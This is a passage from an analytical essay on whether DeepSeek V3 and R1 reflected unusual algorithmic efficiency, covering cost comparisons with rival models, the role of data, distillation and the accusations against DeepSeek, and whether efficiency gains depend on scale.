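| 10x | Epoch AI researcher's best guess, all training | 7.7–14 | 2.6 |
| 16x | Catch-up progress, median | 10–20 | 3.2 |
| 60x | Catch-up progress, weighted average | 22–61 | 5.5 |
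| | **Actual saving** | **3.6–9** | **11.5** |

V3's saving looks ordinary when compared with Claude. Every rate from 3x to 10x a year predicts a saving that overlaps with the actual range, and V3 cost more than the catch-up rates predict. The saving compared with Llama is far larger than any of the rates predicts. It was 11.5x in five months, which would need a rate of about 350x a year. At 4x a year, it would take 21 months.

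Most of the difference between the two comparisons probably comes from Meta's methods. If Amodei's figures are right, Anthropic could have trained a model of V3's quality for $10 million to $25 million in early 2024, before Llama 3.1 was released. Llama's chip time cost about $62 million. If V3 and Llama were equally good, Meta was 2.5 to 6 times less efficient than Anthropic, while DeepSeek was only 1.8 to 4.5 times more efficient than Anthropic had been 7 to 10 months before V3. Multiplied together, these two gaps account for the factor of 11.

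An efficiency trend should track the best methods available at each date. Llama is a poor starting point because Meta deliberately chose a conservative design, so a comparison with it measures Meta's lag as well as DeepSeek's progress. Sonnet is better in principle, but its cost is known only roughly, and only from Amodei. The range is so wide that V3's gain over Sonnet fits any rate from about 2x to 13x a year. The comparison could have revealed a huge leap and did not, but it is too imprecise to distinguish above-average progress from average progress.

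GPT-4 gives a rough third comparison. OpenAI released it 21 months before V3, and outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times V3's. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, the expected reduction over 21 months is about 7x, and at 4x a year it is about 11x. V3 was also the better model, so its efficiency gain must have been larger than 6x, which is again consistent with the trend.

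Like Amodei, Epoch AI concluded that V3 continued a long-running trend and was not highly unusual, even though it had used about a tenth of the compute of Llama, the model Epoch compared it with. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's own estimates of the trend, which imply at most a 2.6-fold saving over the five months between the two models. The conclusion is easier to defend when V3 is compared with Claude or GPT-4.

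### How much of the trend is better data

GPT-2 and V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI points out that efficiency gains of 10x a year would make V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which seems far too much for the changes in architecture between them. Some improvements may matter more at larger scale, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Better training data may also account for a large part of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

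In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge based the claim in his title on his experience in the field and admitted that he had no detailed evidence. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the benchmarks. Millidge counted fine-grained experts and better expert balancing, two of the methods in V3, among the minor algorithmic improvements. He suggested testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data.

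*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took one openly published training recipe and one public text dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut it by a factor of 12. Replacing both cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57x a year. If the two gains were independent, the combined factor would be about 44, so they seem to overlap.

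The experiment supports Millidge, but only for small models. V3's training took about 300,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. A small model has little capacity and needs to use it on good text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The 2019 and 2025 recipes were both for dense models, so the experiment didn't test mixture of experts, which accounts for most of V3's saving. The researchers think that architectural research has been valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, a benefit that a test at fixed compute can't show.

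V3's results seem to have more than one cause. Better data may account for much of its lead over Llama in mathematics and programming, but it can't explain why V3 used so few FLOP per token.

Better data counts as slack, since it improves results on existing chips. Its gains may arrive more slowly than those from a new algorithm, because companies have to collect the data and pay people to write and check it. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI each earn about $1 billion a year, mostly from this kind of work for large AI companies. Filtering the same web pages more carefully must also eventually stop helping. However, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could test many such improvements by trial and error. In that case, progress on data might speed up a lot.

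### Slack on a steady trend

There could have been slack even if V3 was on trend. At a rate of 4x a year, three years of research improves efficiency by a factor of 64 on the same hardware. Developers could have had much of V3's efficiency earlier if they had known which published ideas to combine and how to make them work. The trend shows developers using up this slack over time, and V3 continued that process.

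Evidence for an overhang would have to show that large efficiency gains can arrive much faster than the trend. On the compute-centric measure, takeoff spans a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. With no growth in physical compute, this would take between six and seven years if efficiency improved 4x a year, or four years at 10x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5x a year. Combined with 4x efficiency gains, that would cover the distance in about three years, which is fast but not a sudden jump. By Amodei's figures, V3 was 1.8 to 4.5 times as efficient as Sonnet, a gain that would take between 5 and 13 months at 4x a year. DeepSeek achieved it 7 to 10 months after Sonnet.

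The gains would also have to produce an unusually large improvement in the best models soon after V3's release. Amodei expected American and Chinese companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's methods they had not already discovered and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars.

A steady past trend is also weak evidence about how much room for algorithmic improvement remains. Forethought argues that if many improvements become useful only as compute grows, the past rate is a weaker guide to what researchers will find at larger scales. The next set of improvements could be larger or smaller than the last.

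A sudden takeoff would still be possible even if today's models had little slack. Byrnes thinks developers usually get close to the limit of a given approach quickly, and he reads the history of language models as weak support for this. But he expects language models to be replaced eventually by a different approach that needs very little compute, which would make it quick to test and improve. If developers brought that approach close to its limit just as quickly, capabilities could rise very suddenly. A long series of large efficiency gains in language models would be evidence against his view, because it would suggest that a new approach would also take many years to refine.

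## The case that DeepSeek was catching up on a path others had paid for

DeepSeek kept pace with the cost trend on a much smaller budget than its American rivals had. One explanation is that those rivals had already done much of the expensive work. By late 2024, published papers described mixture of experts, and OpenAI's o1 had shown that reasoning training worked. A company that wanted to build a strong language model could also hire researchers who knew these methods and train on answers collected from the leaders' models. If DeepSeek's savings came mainly from these advantages, its costs show what a follower needs to spend, but they are much weaker evidence of what the leaders could have saved when they had no one to follow.

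Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis of invention, copying and distillation concerns companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. An advantage narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one, so a trick that makes both twice as efficient leaves the gap at a factor of ten.

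### New methods and copied methods

A shortage of chips gives a company a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. A richer company may prefer a proven recipe because a failed training run would cost it far more. Epoch AI cites latent attention and GRPO as signs of DeepSeek's good judgement in research. But testing ideas also takes compute, and AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important advances, including modern transformer language models and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks that companies with little compute will probably be slow to invent new methods.

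Copying is faster. In Epoch AI's best-documented example, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's version, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the original, and took roughly half as much compute. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient. A copy can take less compute simply because it is worse, which is also a reason for caution about V3.

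Reasoning models spread even faster. Several companies released one within months of o1, some using several times less training compute, and R1 came out four months after OpenAI first released o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, the hard part was knowing what to try, and the work itself was fairly easy for a company with a good base model.

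Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research. The leading companies also learn methods from others by reading published papers, and DeepSeek's open releases make its methods especially easy to adopt.

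### What distillation can transfer

Distillation gives followers a clearer advantage because the company with the best model has no stronger one to learn from. Some of the best measurements of this advantage come from DeepSeek's own work with R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the results for the Qwen models, with R1 and GPT-4o for comparison.

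| Model | Active parameters | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | DeepSeek's full training process | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | Distillation from R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
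| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | Distillation from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | not public | No reasoning training | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

At 32 billion parameters, distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, with a margin of more than 25 points on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. But it adds that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

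Distillation is also very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples contained about 4 billion tokens. Using the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for one pass takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a four-thousandth of V3's training compute. At V3's chip speed and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1,300. This excludes the earlier costs of building R1 and generating the samples.

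Epoch AI describes these Qwen models as having learned from R1's probabilities for each possible token, which outsiders usually can't see in full. DeepSeek, however, reports that it used ordinary fine-tuning on written samples, so anyone who can collect enough of a model's written reasoning could do the same.

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation from R1 cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It suspects that such figures rely too much on particular benchmarks, so it also looked for student models that kept about 95% of their teachers' performance across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training recipe, so Epoch AI treats the factor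 of six as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teacher models. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially tests of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy. Its "weak guess" is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. For example, if distillation cut the compute a follower needed by a factor of three to five, the follower would still need two to three times as much as it had.

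Epoch AI also expects the benefit to have limits. Student models lose ability as they get smaller, and it would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad skills. A model probably also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well at many kinds of task. And a leading company can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers.

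### The cheap replications of early 2025

Three research projects from January and early February 2025 show how little a follower can spend on reasoning training. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released Sky-T1 ten days before R1 and TinyZero a few days after it. A group led from Stanford University then released s1. Sky-T1 and s1 used distillation, while TinyZero applied R1-Zero's method to arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target.

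| Project | Starting model | Training data | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples, with answers from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview | Under $450 | 43.3% on AIME 2024 (40.0% for o1-preview) |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about $14 at $2 an hour | 56.7% on AIME 2024 (44.6% for o1-preview) |
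| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic puzzles that software could check, with no teacher model | Under $30 | Learned to search for solutions and check them on these puzzles |

The comparison is with o1-preview, the weaker first version of o1. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Sky-T1's lead amounts to one of them. On GPQA Diamond, both distilled models scored below 60%, while o1-preview scored above 70%. They had reproduced much of o1-preview's skill at competition mathematics but not its wider knowledge of science. R1 was well ahead of both models.

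The s1 group chose its 1,000 questions from about 59,000 candidates, and training on all 59,000 helped little more. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the training probably brought out ability that the Qwen model already had. The group also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

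All three projects depended on base models that Alibaba had paid to train. If Alibaba used the same 18 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as for the 72-billion-parameter version, training the smaller model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3 took. The $14 or $450 therefore paid for only the last step of a process that had already cost millions of dollars.

TinyZero is more relevant to how DeepSeek built R1, because it wasn't trained on a stronger model's outputs. It supports DeepSeek's claim that reinforcement learning can make a model check its own work. But it showed this on only one narrow kind of puzzle, so it isn't a cheap version of R1.

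### The accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. Scientific American cites media reports from that month that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1. OpenAI did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check the claim.

DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It said that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it did not deliberately add such answers during the final phase of pretraining.

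Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was one of the referees. He couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples, but he thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them, given other groups' replication attempts.

DeepSeek also had no easy way to copy o1's reasoning. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* points out that o1 hid its reasoning steps from users, whereas R1 shows its own. DeepSeek therefore couldn't simply collect o1's steps as the s1 group collected Gemini's. This makes direct copying less likely, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of distillation. DeepSeek could have used o1's final answers or asked another model to reconstruct the steps.

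Outsiders can't settle the matter from DeepSeek's publications. The company released samples of its reinforcement learning and rejection sampling data, but not its full training data, with the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a review that criticizes this lack of disclosure and the difficulty of reproducing the work. The denial reported in Scientific American covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It doesn't rule out other uses of rival models, such as helping to train V3 as a chat assistant.

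The accusations of 2026 are more detailed but mostly concern later work. In a memo sent to the US House select committee on competition with China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. The Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, links this to the training of R1's successor. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees being used to get round its access restrictions, including through third-party services that hid where requests came from, and that the employees had written code to automatically collect model outputs for distillation. The News reported that neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

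Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000, or about 1%. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", based partly on IP addresses and request metadata. It said it had traced accounts in DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers.

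Anthropic described three uses that DeepSeek had made of Claude:

- DeepSeek asked Claude to set out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. This produces training data for a reasoning model even when the original reasoning is hidden.
- It had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.
- It asked for replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censorship, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

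DeepSeek appears to have taken much less from Claude than MiniMax did. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange when estimating MiniMax's data. At that rate, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. This could still have been useful, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples. But Anthropic doesn't name the DeepSeek models that benefited or say when the exchanges took place, so its account isn't evidence that distillation explains V3 or R1.

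Epoch AI also mentions, as evidence, comparisons of the words and phrases that different models overuse. One suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on outputs of OpenAI's models to training on outputs of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight this deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's. Models can also pick up similar phrasing from web pages that contain another model's answers.

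Some American officials and policy analysts have gone further than the public evidence. In written testimony to the same House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He added that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1. But the examples DeepSeek describes for the first stage of R1's training came from R1-Zero, its own earlier model. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports a more general warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. His warning is consistent with Epoch AI's results on narrow tests, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek built its 2025 models this way.

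OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic uses its accusations against DeepSeek to argue for export controls. But only they can see the traffic on their own services. Their claims about DeepSeek's later conduct are credible, though nobody outside the companies has been able to check them fully. About R1, the public record establishes only that its base model was trained on some text written by OpenAI's models.

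### How closely followers trail the leaders

If followers depend on leaders, they should stay close behind without overtaking them. Epoch AI finds that the most capable open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a "constant-ish lag", even though the gap in training compute has grown. In October 2025 it estimated the average lag at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Both estimates use an index that combines many benchmarks. They probably differ partly because Meta, whose models were among the best open ones in 2023 and 2024, is American.

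These lags allow a rough check on how much help followers get. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 4x, the leaders' effective compute grows 20x a year. A model three months behind then has about half of the leaders' effective compute, and one seven months behind has about a sixth. To stay that close with a tenth of the leaders' physical compute, a company would have to be 1.7 to 4.7 times as efficient as the leaders. This fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap several times over. However, the growth rates are uncertain, and the tenfold gap is in companies' total compute, not the compute used to train one model.

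We can't tell from the lag which advantage the followers are using. Epoch AI's own, simpler explanation is that the gap in capability has stayed fairly steady because the overall gap in compute probably has too. Companies with different budgets would also stay a steady distance apart if they improved their methods independently at the same rate. But the lag is evidence against DeepSeek having found a very large saving that its rivals lacked, because a lasting advantage of more than tenfold should have let it overtake companies with ten times its compute.

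The lag also doesn't directly measure cost. An open-weight model released three months after the leader's may have cost a tenth as much or nearly the same amount.

### What copying leaves unexplained

Even if others had found all the savings and DeepSeek had copied them, we would still need to explain why such savings were possible on existing chips. A defender of the slack view can argue that the efficient methods worked all along, and that developers who didn't use them were wasting compute.

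This reply is convincing for published methods. Sparse experts save FLOP for whoever uses them. Distilling a rival's outputs could have raised V3's benchmark scores, and so made its compute-equivalent gain look larger, but it can't reduce the FLOP that V3 needs per token.

The reply also works fairly well for reasoning training. Reinforcement learning improved even a Qwen model older than o1, so somebody could have tried it earlier. o1 gave later developers confidence that the attempt would succeed, so they could spend less on other ideas. Searching through those ideas costs money and slows the use of slack, but it isn't a physical limit on what the chips can do.

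Distillation is harder to interpret. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could evidently hold more skill than its own trial and error had found. A better training method might close that gap without a teacher, which would make the gap algorithmic slack. Alternatively, a larger model may have to discover the solutions first, whatever the training method. The savings from distillation would then help developers catch up to the frontier but not advance it.

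## Whether efficiency gains depend on large amounts of compute

Before a company can copy a method, someone has to find it and show that it works. If that takes a lot of compute, the years of heavy spending before V3 contributed to DeepSeek's savings. If it takes little, better methods can accumulate while the stock of chips stays the same, and a company that combines them can make large gains without buying more chips.

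Efficiency gains could depend on large amounts of compute in two ways. A method's gain may be scale-dependent, meaning that it saves a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. Researchers may also need large experiments to discover the method or to trust it. The two often occur together, because people easily dismiss a method that does nothing in a small experiment, but either can occur without the other.

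### Transformers compared with older networks

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study Byrnes relied on, is the most direct test of whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT first posted it in November 2025. Earlier estimates implied that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's group tried to identify which improvements produced this gain.

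The first experiments were ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and comparing the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding token positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17.

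The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains. Four changes made since 2017 gave a combined gain of 1.33, while multiplying their separate gains gives 3.55. Moving from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design before the transformer, to a modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best with others of their own generation, as a Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Multiplying the separate gains of V3's methods could also overestimate their combined effect.

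The group then trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted this equation to the best results at each level of compute *C*:

error = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model can remove. A larger α means the error falls faster as compute grows. The modern transformer had an α of 0.093, and the LSTM had an α of 0.067. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. A transformer with 2017-era components had an α of 0.089, so the later changes to components barely changed α.

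A second gain that grows with compute came from a correction to scaling advice. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach's group calculated the benefit of this correction from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the advice of the time. For many models, it is unclear whether they had.

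At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the study's level for notable models of 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain since the LSTM is a factor of about 3,360. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the corrected balance 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two, whose gains depend on the amount of compute, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which the study uses because the factors multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since the LSTM could amount to a factor of only 20.

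However, the extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI noted that the LSTM runs in the study's first version used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

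The study also covers nothing after 2023 and did not test data, tokenizers or mixture of experts, so it shows that some large gains have depended on scale, but not that V3's did.

### Measuring progress from different starting points

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model researchers use as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise built the same way. They assume such a model needs half as much compute as a dense transformer at every scale.

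Every model in the series has a gain of 2 over dense transformers, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even though nobody invents anything during those years, because the transformer's advantage widens as compute increases. A researcher who sees the 63% figure might mistakenly conclude that people were making steady discoveries and would keep making them if compute stopped growing.

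A rate of 10x a year would imply a millionfold gain from GPT-2 to V3. The choice of reference also limits how much of that gain scale dependence can explain. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison excludes the largest gain in the study, the switch to transformers. The corrected balance between model size and data came after GPT-2, but the study's formula puts that gain at about 29x at V3's compute, far short of a millionfold.

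### Methods that only help large models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, divides methods into two kinds. Compute-independent methods give similar gains at every scale, while compute-dependent methods give large gains with more compute but little benefit, or even harm, at small scale. From published results, the researchers estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and they consider both compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they examined had gains below 2.

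The researchers tested some of the methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Method | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| These two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
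| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier tokens | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods did improve with size, as the researchers had predicted, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. The combined gain from the methods labelled compute-independent fell by almost half, which doesn't fit that label well. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both attention methods reached a lower error than the baseline on that model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. Every run stopped after 50,000 of the about 600,000 steps that full training would have taken. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, and it did not test mixture of experts.

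Sanderson's group used V3 as its first case study. V3 took one-eleventh as much chip time to train as Llama 3.1 405B, which the group saw as a sign that models could continue to improve even if compute stopped growing. But the group warned that the two models differed in their chips and in other methods besides mixture of experts. For the gain from mixture of experts alone, it preferred a sevenfold figure from Google's comparison of a Switch Transformer with a dense model.

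Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, gave the case a different emphasis in the Epoch AI guest essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that V3's most effective methods were compute-dependent and "work best at scale". The two readings are compatible. V3 was cheap to train for a late-2024 model, but its training run took about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 level in Gundlach's extrapolation, so it was large enough to benefit from methods that smaller models couldn't use.

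Josephson guessed that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains, and concluded that laboratories with a lot of compute have a strong research advantage. Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, objected that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also pointed out that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though fewer experiments were at frontier scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. But DeepSeek and many other companies also have hundreds of chips, so this reply considerably weakens his conclusion about the advantage of large laboratories.

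### V3's methods one by one

Mixture of experts matters most to this question because it accounts for most of V3's saving in FLOP. Gundlach's group assumed a constant gain of about 2×, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought thinks the gain is larger and grows with compute, relying partly on *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024). *Scaling Laws* found that the efficiency gap between sparse and dense models widens as model size and training compute increase. Forethought interprets its results as a gain of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

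The other paper it cites, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), made the kind of controlled comparison that DeepSeek's V3 report lacks. The paper predicted a more than sevenfold efficiency gain at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time, the same share that V3's router picks. To test this, the researchers trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a lower error and did slightly better on benchmarks, using about a seventh of the compute.

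Other work gives less support to the idea that the gain grows with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that adding experts can mainly change constants rather than exponents, in which case the gain would be the same at every scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the benefit of routing tokens to experts shrank as models grew. That study used fixed datasets, while Krajewski's group also varied the amount of training data and the size of the experts, which may explain why their results differ.

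If mixture of experts gives a constant gain of 2, better data and other causes must account for a factor of almost 6 in V3's 11.5-fold advantage over Llama. If it gives 7 or more, they must account for a factor of at most 1.6. The controlled comparison makes the larger figure more believable, but V3 used about 650 times as much compute as the sparse model in that test.

V3's other methods depend on scale in different ways, or hardly at all:

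- *Latent attention* saves memory when the model runs. Sanderson's group classed its predecessor, multi-query attention, as compute-dependent because memory becomes a bigger problem in larger models. It made generating text about 12 times faster but had no effect on training compute.
- *Balancing by a bias term* gave the same small improvement in DeepSeek's models of one billion and three billion parameters, but it is useful only in a mixture-of-experts model.
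- *Multi-token prediction* shows no consistent trend between DeepSeek's two test models.
- *FP8 training* makes each FLOP cheaper by a roughly fixed factor, even for a small developer with only a few recent chips.
- *DualPipe* is useful only when developers spread training over many chips.

R1's reasoning training probably depends on scale too, because DeepSeek's attempts with smaller models failed. Forethought adds that small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance. But nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute.

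The gains from better data may instead shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper that Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, some of the recent progress in data helps small developers more than leading ones.

### The compute behind the discoveries

Barnett studied how methods are discovered more directly, by adding up the compute used in the published experiments behind 36 methods in Llama 3 and V3. The table gives his figures for the methods in V3 and compares each with the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used in V3's training run.

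| Method | Published experiments (FLOP) | Share of V3's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained mixture of experts | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3.6% |
| Latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.7% |
| Balancing by a bias term | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| Multi-token prediction, original version | 3.9 × 10²³ | 12% |
| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's version | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.3% |
| FP8 training of language models (2023) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3% |
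| Splitting the backward pass (2023), used in DualPipe | Negligible | – |

Some of these are among the most expensive discoveries in Barnett's catalogue. Only seven of the 36 methods took more than 10²³ FLOP, and V3 used five of them. A limit of 10²¹ FLOP per method would have allowed half of the catalogue but none of the five methods that DeepSeek developed itself. (The fifth, missing from the table, is a check that models can learn to fill in gaps in a text.)

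Still, these amounts of compute are small for a company like DeepSeek. Its own five methods took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, a sixth of V3's training run. The cluster that trained V3 could have done that much computation in about nine days at the speed its chips achieved for V3.

DualPipe shows that a method can be useful only at large scale and still take little compute to discover. Researchers tested splitting the backward pass, a technique DualPipe uses, on hardware equivalent to about 16 A100 chips. They didn't need to train whole models, because rearranging a calculation doesn't change its result. A quarter of the methods in the catalogue took negligible FLOP to test for this reason. Some of those still needed a large cluster. One method that Meta used to spread training over many chips took the equivalent of more than 1,500 A100s to test.

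Barnett's totals cover only published experiments, so they leave out most failures and much of the later testing at larger scale. If Interconnects is right that experiments for V3 took two to four times as much compute as the final run, the published work on DeepSeek's five methods used only 4% to 8% as much compute as those experiments. Large-scale tests can also reveal problems that don't appear in small ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

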